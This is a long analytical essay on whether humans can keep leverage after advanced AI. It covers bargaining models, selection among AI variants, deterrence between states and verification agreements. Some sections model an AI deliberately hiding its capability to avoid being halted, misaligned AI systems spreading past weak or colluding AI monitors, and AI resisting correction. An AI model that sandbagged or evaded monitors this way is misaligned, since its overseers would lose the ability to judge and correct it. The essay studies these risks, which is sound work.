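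Culture has also depended on people, because ideas used to spread only through human minds. An idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

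Using one of these systems to correct another could leave citizens with less power. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, this would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A state that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain great power over what they read and believed. The systems can also make each other worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to win friendly laws and favourable public attitudes, and AI-run industries could do the same on a larger scale.

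Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect most of these to delay the loss of human influence at best. Each reduces the wealth AI could create, so companies will look for ways around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that do not.

Honest AI systems that were on people's side could presumably warn everyone where this was heading. Duvenaud accepts that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent such failures of coordination, but points out that political leaders regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers. The mechanism as a whole is plausible, and its speed is unknown. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control in a way that leads to its extinction.

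Gradual disempowerment differs from the accumulative collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, because civilisation might grow richer and more orderly the whole time. If humans' loss of influence became irreversible, it would still be a decisive outcome, even though nobody living through it could name the year it happened.

### What a bargain guarantees

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni asks when a peaceful deal with AI would leave people better off than they were before AI existed. A deal can be better for people than having no deal and still leave them worse off than before. Suppose a fisher earns 100 a year from a lake, and a new factory could pollute the lake and cut that income to 40. If the factory offers 50 for permission to pollute, the fisher should accept, because the alternative is 40. Both sides prefer this peaceful deal to a quarrel, but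 the fisher has lost half of what the lake used to bring in.

The fisher's baseline is 100, and the disagreement point, which is what the fisher gets if bargaining fails, is 40. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point. Goldstein and others have shown that both sides can do better in peace than in war, but this leaves open whether people would be better off than they were before AI.

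In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. If humans receive a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and people had everything, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which means that people can reach the same payoff with less. They need a share of only 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, a tenth of them is enough.

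An AI that does not care about people will give them resources only to keep their help. Let θ (theta) be the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them. Human help then accounts for the remaining 1 − θ, and the AI will pay no more than that. Trade can leave both sides better off only if

1/s < 1 − θ.

With s = 10, this requires θ to be below 0.9. (The share that keeps human workers and their infrastructure going must also be smaller than 1 − θ.) Comparative advantage does not remove the condition. If θ is 0.95, people still add a useful 5%, but they need 10%. Competition among AI systems for human partners does not help either, because it can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ.

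The condition for trade does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but also gives up a thousand times as much in exchange. So trade could in principle survive any amount of AI progress, as long as AI still depended on people.

Human leverage could survive even if AI's dependence on people shrank towards nothing, as long as the share of resources people need shrank faster. Suppose human help accounts for 90% of AI output today and people need half of all resources to match their old standard of living. If the value of their help halves every five years and the share they need halves every ten, trade stops covering their needs after about eight and a half years. If the two rates are swapped, trade always covers them. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. People's need for food, land and energy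 has a physical minimum, but that minimum could become a tiny share of a growing economy.

Threats are the other source of leverage. Let γ be the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The condition becomes 1/s < 1 − θ + γ. If the AI needs nobody and s is 10, people must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. Suppose they could always destroy 20 units. That would be 20% of the output of an AI able to produce 100 units, which is enough, but only 2% of the output of one able to produce 1,000, which is not. Mohseni does not count a peace that depends on threats alone as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

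People may not get a deal that benefits them even when one is possible. Suppose the AI depends on people completely, s is 10, and 5% of resources is enough to keep them working. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only that 5%, provided they would get even less if bargaining broke down. Their payoff would be 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. Across thousands of combinations of assumptions, a deal good for both sides was possible without any alignment in 62% of cases, but bargaining led to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities.

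### Leverage for whom

The argument so far assumes that people bargain as one party, which they rarely do. If an AI can buy the same service from several groups, they will undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be with no deal, however badly the AI needs the service. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot buy elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips.

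Mohseni works through an example in which 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. With s = 10 and a capability of 100, this elite stays better off than before AI, even with no alignment, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people whose work is easy to replace. A chip monopoly could keep humanity's average living standard high while most people became poorer than they are now.

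### How much alignment would have to replace it

Once AI is fully independent and people can no longer do it much harm, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. In the model, an AI with alignment α gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own goal. Let κ (kappa) be its capability, or how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Leaving people the share they need costs it κ/s of its goal and brings them a payoff of 0.63, so α must be at least

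(κ/s) / (κ/s + 0.63).

The table gives this minimum for s = 10. It also shows the alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power, and the minimum if s rises as fast as the AI's capability.

| AI capability | Minimum alignment, s = 10 | Needed if the AI has all the bargaining power, s = 10 | Minimum if s equals capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
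| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.61 |

A rise in the required alignment from 0.61 to 0.99 reflects a large change in the underlying weights. An AI with a capability of 10 must give people's payoff 1.6 times the weight it gives its own goal, and one with a capability of 1,000 must give it 158 times the weight. These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so saying that a real system has an alignment of 0.9 would mean nothing on its own. In any fixed units, though, the required alignment climbs towards 1, provided the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's.

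Small errors in what an AI cares about also matter more. Training may teach it to care about something measurable that only partly tracks human welfare. Suppose an AI with a capability of 1,000 gives this measure 300 times the weight of its own goal, which would be enough if the measure tracked welfare perfectly. If only half of the measure reflects welfare, the effective weight is 150, which is too low.

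### The passage from dependence to independence

People could refuse to let AI become independent. This is the commitment problem that Goldstein describes, except that people halt development instead of going to war. In Mohseni's model, people have one chance to stop development, after which they must accept whatever deal a stronger AI offers. They stop if they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one, even when both sides would have preferred to continue development and share the gains.

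Partial alignment can make people more likely to halt even when continuing could leave both them and the AI better off. In a worked example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and its later independence and bargaining power vary across many cases. With no alignment, such halts occur in 65% of cases. With an alignment of 0.8, they occur in 86%, because a more aligned AI gives people a better deal now and so more to lose. The share falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

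In the model, these halts are wasteful because both sides miss out on gains. They look more attractive to someone who wants to keep the future open, because a halt preserves human leverage and repeated halts are one way the future could stay unresolved for a long time. But in the model, a single decision-maker acts for humanity, and its halt always works. In practice, every company and government would have to stop each time.

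People would also have to know when to halt an AI. If they halt every AI that looks highly capable, a capable AI has good reason to look weak. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 60% of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then has an expected gain of 40, so the AI should hide whenever the drawbacks of doing so are smaller than that. An aligned AI faces the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its ability would not show that it was hostile. This result assumes that highly capable systems are fairly rare, since people would otherwise distrust even those that looked weak. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, and recommends against basing a halt on capability alone.

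### Selection among AI systems

In a population of many AI variants, those that care about people may not be the ones that spread. An aligned AI leaves some resources to people, while a misaligned one can keep those resources and use them to grow. Let x be the share of resources that aligned variants leave to people, q the chance that monitors detect a misaligned variant, and σ (sigma) the fraction of its resources that a detected variant loses. Misaligned variants spread whenever their expected loss from detection, σq, is less than x.

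Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of resources, and a misaligned variant that is caught loses half of what it has. If monitors catch 90% of misaligned variants, the expected loss is 45%, and misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch 30%, the expected loss is 15%, and misaligned variants gain five percentage points on aligned ones each period. They would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 92 periods. That might take centuries if a period is the time between major generations of models, or a few months if AI systems can copy themselves every day.

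The outlook is more fragile if AI systems do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors may let offenders go. With q now standing for the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, the population has a tipping point at

1 − x/(σq).

If the misaligned share is below this level, it shrinks to nothing. If it is above, it grows until it has taken over.

| Detection rate when every monitor is aligned | Expected loss for an offender | Misaligned share at the tipping point |
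|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 56% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 45% | 22.5% | 11% |
| 40% | 20% | 0 |

At a detection rate of 90%, a society could recover even if half of its AI systems became misaligned, but at 45% it could not recover if 12% did. If AI systems became better at hiding, detection might fall this far without anyone noticing, and nothing visible would change until the misaligned share passed the tipping point. More generous AI systems are also easier to displace, because a larger x handicaps them more.

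One very well-aligned AI would not make up for less aligned ones. When several AI systems all care about people to some degree, each would prefer that another give to them. The AIs that care most give the most, so they grow slowest. Mohseni proves that, without sanctions, the human share eventually drops to the pre-AI baseline or lower if any AI with resources falls below the alignment threshold.

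This argument depends on AI variants growing by keeping resources for themselves, which they mostly do not do at the moment. Companies copy the models that customers pay for and retire the ones that misbehave in public. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and it can favour helpful behaviour, as Lo and Zhao's model also allows. In Mohseni's terms, a customer who leaves or a developer who withdraws a model imposes a sanction. The danger grows as AI systems start to earn and spend money without much supervision. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights that would move AI systems in that direction, which is one reason their proposed limits on copying matter.

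### Objections and replies

An AI's goals might be satiable. If it wanted only to run one laboratory, and had it, it would lose nothing by leaving people the rest. Mohseni accepts this. In the sweep, 42% of cases needed an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when that value stayed fixed. An AI with such goals might still resist correction, and the more often people would correct it, the more aligned it must be to accept their control. If people care as much about being able to correct AI as about what they consume, the required alignment is up to 0.5 when full control would let them correct it half of the time, and up to 0.17 when it would let them correct it only a tenth of the time.

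I would expect selection to be the greater difficulty, but satiable goals are still worth pursuing.

An AI that stops acquiring resources once it has enough will lose ground to one that keeps acquiring them, so satiable goals protect people only if someone also prevents AIs with insatiable goals from spreading.

If the economy grows a thousandfold, supporting people at their old standard of living might take only a thousandth of it. The last column of the alignment table shows how much this could help, since the minimum stays at 0.61 however capable the AI becomes. With growth, a little kindness from the AI could do more for people, but some kindness is still necessary, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to give them even a thousandth.

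An AI that does not need people might leave them alone, as Barnett suggests. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before. The partnership would end, but nobody would be poorer. People could become poorer, however, if AI systems want things that people use. The systems could outbid them for land and electricity without attacking anyone.

Unequal partnerships in nature sometimes last for a very long time, but they can end when one partner no longer needs the other. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have lived in their hosts since long before there were animals, and their hosts still need them. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired a way to manage without them. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. People start from a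 much better position than horses, which never had votes, property or weapons, but the decline of horses is still a reason not to rely on usefulness alone.

Laws might still bind AI systems after people lose the power to enforce them, which is roughly what Hanson hopes for. Mohseni replies that somebody must enforce them, so people would depend on the goodwill of other AI systems or, if AI remains an obedient tool, of whoever owns it. Hanson expects AI systems to enforce the law for their own sake, but that helps people only if the law covers people too.

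Mohseni's central result is close to true by definition, since an AI that neither needs, fears nor cares about people has no reason to give them anything. The open question is whether AI will reach that point. Mohseni assumes that AI's independence rises with its capability and that people's power to do damage does not keep up. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AI systems this powerful, so they and Mohseni disagree less about the eventual outcome than about how long it will take to get there.

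If people permanently lost all leverage, that would be a decisive outcome even if AI systems treated them kindly, because AI would shape the future and people would live on its terms. AI systems might keep competing with one another, though, which would leave unsettled which of them was in charge.

### Competition between values

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values might lose out even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted (Carlsmith, 2025). He thinks human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive in the long run, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard, for example, use the guard's labour to protect the children they care about. People might similarly hire AI systems to earn, negotiate and fight for them, so human values could stay powerful without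 human work.

Whether this succeeds depends on what kind of competition the AI systems face. In an arms race, both sides spend resources that they would rather use for something else. Everyone would gain from an agreement to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

A rival that values the race for its own sake is a harder case. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, whereas most agents want resources in order to do something with them. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and it has no reason to sign a treaty against doing so. If a 1% advantage compounded with every round of expansion, locusts that began with 1% of all resources would hold half of them after about 460 rounds. Less exotic differences could also put agents at a disadvantage, such as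 refusing to lie, stopping to reflect, or having fragile humans to protect.

One member of Carlsmith's audience objected that markets reward those who give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever has money. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to become gradually less responsive to people for the same reason.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least from locusts, and finds this frightening. Somebody would need the power to stop certain kinds of agents from arising or growing too strong, and that power could easily turn into tyranny or stagnation. An unresolved future has the same problem. Unlimited competition may slowly remove the values that make such a future worth having, but an authority strong enough to limit competition everywhere would be close to a singleton.

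The problem may be avoidable if defence is much easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance of this at about 80% for conflicts in space, because distances are so great that whoever arrives first could easily protect a region. Locusts would then reduce the expected value of the future by about 20%. The 80% is little more than a guess, since nobody has fought a war between stars. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence, and other commenters point out that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that a small group might be able to start a chain reaction that destroyed everything it reached.

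### What the workshops concluded

Researchers have held a series of workshops on whether any stable and good arrangement could follow AGI. The first took place on 14 July 2025, alongside a machine learning conference. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists the organisers as Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit. All four co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their pessimism is not independent of that paper.

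The workshop speakers disagreed about how much competition harms people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological rivalry can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Richard Ngo suggested that very unequal beings might live together as parents and children do. The comparison is hopeful, but it relies on alignment, because parents care about their children. It gives no reason to think that anything other than alignment can replace leverage.

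Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests still count. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also quotes Duvenaud's worry that such meetings might make it look as if experts had the problem under control, when there was "basically no plan". These were Duvenaud's own views, and the workshop did not issue a joint finding.

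A second workshop met in San Diego on 3 December 2025. In a keynote there (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge asked how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. He calls such a world "AI polytheism", in contrast to the "AI monotheism" of stories in which one system improves itself until it far surpasses everything else. An unresolved future would almost have to be polytheist, since a single dominant AI would settle the question of control.

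*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) describes a third workshop, planned for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley, and lists among its questions whether any equilibria preserve human values that are not competitive. The organisers still regarded this question as open after the first two workshops.

### What to measure

The most useful comparison is between what people contribute to AI and the resources needed to support them. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans. An average could mislead. If machines can do 95% of the work of making chips but nobody can automate the rest, AI may still depend almost wholly on people, because an unfinished chip is useless. Investigators should look for the essential step that is hardest to automate and estimate how long AI systems could run if people stopped doing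 it.

The cost of keeping people is easier to estimate. Economists could price the food, housing, energy and care that made up an ordinary life before AI, and track that total as a share of world output. Trade could keep protecting people for a long time if that share fell faster than AI's dependence on them. If dependence fell faster, that protection would be ending, even if conditions still looked peaceful. Land and electricity prices are especially worth tracking because they would be among the first to rise if AI businesses were outbidding households.

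Drills could show how much damage people could still do. A government might order a large data centre to shut down without warning, record how long it took, and check whether the work had simply moved elsewhere. Monitors also need testing, which researchers could do by planting harmless AI systems that break the rules in known ways and measuring what share the monitors catch. They could then multiply that detection rate by the penalty and compare the result with the share of resources that well-behaved systems leave to people. Mohseni advises drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch, so that one fault does not affect both.

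For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. People could still have control even if these numbers were high, because a board can let AI make nearly every decision and keep the power to overrule it. It would be more informative to see what happens when people try to overrule AI. Human influence would be real if shareholders, voters and courts sometimes reversed AI decisions and the reversals held. If reversals became rare, or if organisations that accepted them kept losing to rivals that did not, the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would already be under way.

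## Whether rival states can deter one another indefinitely

Even if people kept their leverage over AI systems, one state could bring about a decisive outcome by using AI to dominate the others. Rivals might prevent this by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects, or by agreeing to keep AI below a dangerous level. Either arrangement would have to survive false alarms, changes of government and decades of technical progress.

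### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival might use it to develop weapons nobody could resist, or might lose control of it and get everyone killed. Other states would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start one. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

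The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might first secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Today's AI projects are easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

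Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name recalls mutual assured destruction, has to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI system in the first place, whereas nuclear deterrence lets a rival keep its weapons and threatens retaliation if it uses them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a less reassuring precedent than the Cold War.

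### Seeing the danger in time

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, sets out the conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to reach the forbidden goal, and its rivals must be able to explain that line and see when the state crosses it. The rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the prize, and the threatened government must be weighing one against the other.

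States can use spies and satellites to count a rival's chips and data centres, but these counts may be poor guides to its progress in AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less than its American competitors, partly because its algorithms were better. An intelligence agency that watched only for giant data centres could miss a similar advance.

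A state could also see a threat where there is none. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is racing for superintelligence, when China is really preparing a national cloud computing service. If a state watches twenty foreign projects and has a 1% chance each year of wrongly judging any one of them to be an imminent threat, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. If one false alarm in fifty led to a war, the yearly chance of war would be 0.4%, and the chance of at least one war within a century would be 33%. Demanding stronger evidence before a strike would reduce this risk but make it easier to miss a real threat.

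Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce mistakes. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a line it needs inspections to see. It could threaten something easier to identify, such as a rival's ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

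### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. Abecassis thinks it could be much faster. Even a slow recursion might have no obvious start, because companies already use AI in their research and can hand over a little more of the work each month.

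In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast gradual AI development with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. They call gradual development a "salami slicing" problem because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

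Ambiguity probably works better against cyberattacks than it would against AI research. A state gains little by switching off a few American power stations to test the limit, but every small advance in AI makes it richer and stronger, even if the research never crosses the line. Its rivals would therefore have to deter research that it always has reason to continue. Abecassis recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where inspectors would have more to see and more time to respond. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

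### Whether a limited strike would work

A strike on a rival's AI project has to do enough damage to stop it without starting a larger war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the American think tank RAND doubt that either the United States or China could do this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

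Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but they might do too little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Developers who found corruption in a training run could restore an earlier copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Such sabotage might delay a decisive outcome for some years, but it would not stop AI from advancing.

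The threat of a strike might not deter a state from pursuing dominance, even if the strike would succeed. Rehman and colleagues point out that a government loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or refuses and suffers a strike. So the government may as well take the chance and continue. If dominance were worth a hundred times what the project cost, the attempt would still look profitable with a one in ten chance of getting past the saboteurs. A rival could threaten worse punishment, but then the strike would no longer be limited.

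Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could help even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If it kept fortifying its projects and refusing to talk, other states would at least know its intentions. These are good reasons to think threats could slow a race, but weaker evidence that they could stop it.

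A state building advanced AI can also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the chance of future American dominance to an immediate risk of nuclear war, in which case deterrence would protect the American AI project instead of preventing it.

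### Exposed or protected projects

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite strategy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own. Both would keep investing so that neither fell far behind, improve their intelligence about the other's progress, and prepare their societies for cyberattacks and AI accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it.

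Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained by going first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A state should attack only if the value of a successful first strike is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the expense of the attack. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If a first strike has a 90% chance of success, it pays whenever the prize is worth more than 122. If the chance is only 10%, the prize would have to be worth more than 9,100.

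Waiting is reasonably safe under nuclear deterrence because a state keeps its ability to retaliate, but a state that waits during a race to superintelligence may lose that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader would dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI, and that everyone would suffer if it did not. The state in second place therefore could not threaten to punish the leader later, which is why they want it to act before the leader builds superintelligence.

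Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single advance lets one country disarm another. If that is right, leaving data centres exposed only tempts rivals to attack them. But if a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, protecting every project would remove the last means of stopping whoever was ahead. Whether to protect data centres or leave them exposed therefore depends mainly on how quickly a small lead could grow. Nuclear arsenals would need protection in either case, because without secure arsenals a limited attack on a data centre could easily become an unlimited war.

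A leading state could also try to make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into an AI system's governing instructions, and building hardware that prevents it from having certain capabilities. But such measures face the same commitment problem that makes wars between people possible. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once no other country could resist it.

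Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: that China expects American superintelligence would leave it powerless (70%), that it responds with sabotage (60%), and that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). These are personal judgements, and multiplying them assumes that the three are largely independent.

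Nobody in this debate gives a strong reason to expect mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to last for centuries. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to a system with better verification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence might slow progress but probably would not halt it permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became immune to cyberattack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

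### What the nuclear record can show

People have lived with nuclear weapons longer than with any other catastrophic danger they have created. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, which is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the next few centuries than it seems.

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) by multiplying the chances of each step towards it. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three such events would do so. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war also at 10% to 50%. These figures give a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

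Expert surveys can give higher figures, partly because they ask about different events. In 2005, the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%, or about 2.2% a year. The question also covered a single bomb set off by terrorists, so the answer is not an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. No such attack happened, but a 20% estimate already implied that this was the more likely outcome.

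The world would have an 82% chance of going a thousand years without a full-scale nuclear war at Hellman's lowest figure, 0.02% a year, but only a 0.7% chance at his highest, 0.5% a year. Over the first eighty years, the chances are much closer, at 98% and 67%, so the peace since 1945 is little help in choosing between the two figures. As with existential catastrophe, eighty years without a war rule out only a yearly risk above about 3.7%.

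Near misses are more informative because they show how a war might start. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, so Petrov's superiors might well have believed the warning if he had passed it on as real.

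These incidents could be evidence that the safeguards worked or that people were lucky. Officers did find the errors, and in 1979 they had independent sensors to check. But the absence of war does not show that the risk was small. If ten alarms each had a 5% chance of starting a war, there would be about a 60% chance of getting through all ten. Historians would then find ten good decisions and no war, just as they would if the danger had been much smaller.

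Survivorship bias may affect the nuclear record too, since only survivors can count the peaceful years. Suppose people start out equally unsure whether the yearly risk of war is 0.1% or 2%. Eighty peaceful years would normally raise their confidence in the lower figure to 82%. If a war would have left no observers, and observers should allow for this, they can learn nothing from the record and should stay at 50%. If a war would have left half as many observers, the same allowance would put them at about 74%.

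Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction. It is probably small for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Near misses that ended safely also leave records, though a war could destroy the records of the incident that started it. The bias is a more serious problem for AI disasters that would kill everybody, because every observer would see a long absence of such disasters.

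Another reason not to project the nuclear record forward is that it comes from a period when both superpowers could rely on some of their weapons surviving an attack. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports a warning from RAND that AI could undermine this deterrence, mainly by encouraging people to take apocalyptic risks. Wildeford and Delaney think states could probably protect their nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack. If they are wrong, the conditions that held during eighty years of nuclear peace will no longer exist.

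The three powers in the two-hundred-year standoff would still face the risk of nuclear war as well as the risk from AI. Their chance of avoiding full-scale nuclear war for two centuries would be 96% at Hellman's lowest estimate of the risk and 37% at his highest. False alarms about AI projects would lower both figures. Not every nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, but one could destroy the institutions that were keeping AI under control.

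### Agreements to stay below a dangerous level

States could instead agree to keep AI below a certain level and check that everyone complied. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Inspectors would oversee production, and intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres.

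Inspections would have to cover a great many chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors closely examine one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped a thousand compromised devices into production, this test alone would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Other checks would raise that chance, but a few stolen or altered devices might be enough to extract a powerful model.

Their stability condition compares keeping an agreement with cheating on it. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning, P the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. Cheating is worth U(1 − P)W on average, so neither side has a reason to cheat as long as

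U(1 − P)W < 1.

In one example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state then expects to gain by cheating only if W, its chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, is greater than 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If inspectors caught violations quickly, a cheat would probably get little advantage and W would stay closer to 0.5. The threshold changes a good deal with the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe.

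| Value of winning, relative to cooperation | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 40% | Cheating never pays |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

If winning were worth four times as much as cooperation, even instant detection would not keep the agreement together, because an evenly matched state would have a 50% chance of winning and cheating would pay at anything above 28%. A high risk of catastrophe helps sustain the agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that cheating never pays if this risk is above 1/U, where U is the value of winning relative to cooperation, but the threshold that follows from their own inequality is 1 − 1/U. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, the risk has to exceed one in three rather than two in three, so on this point agreements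 are easier to sustain than they say.

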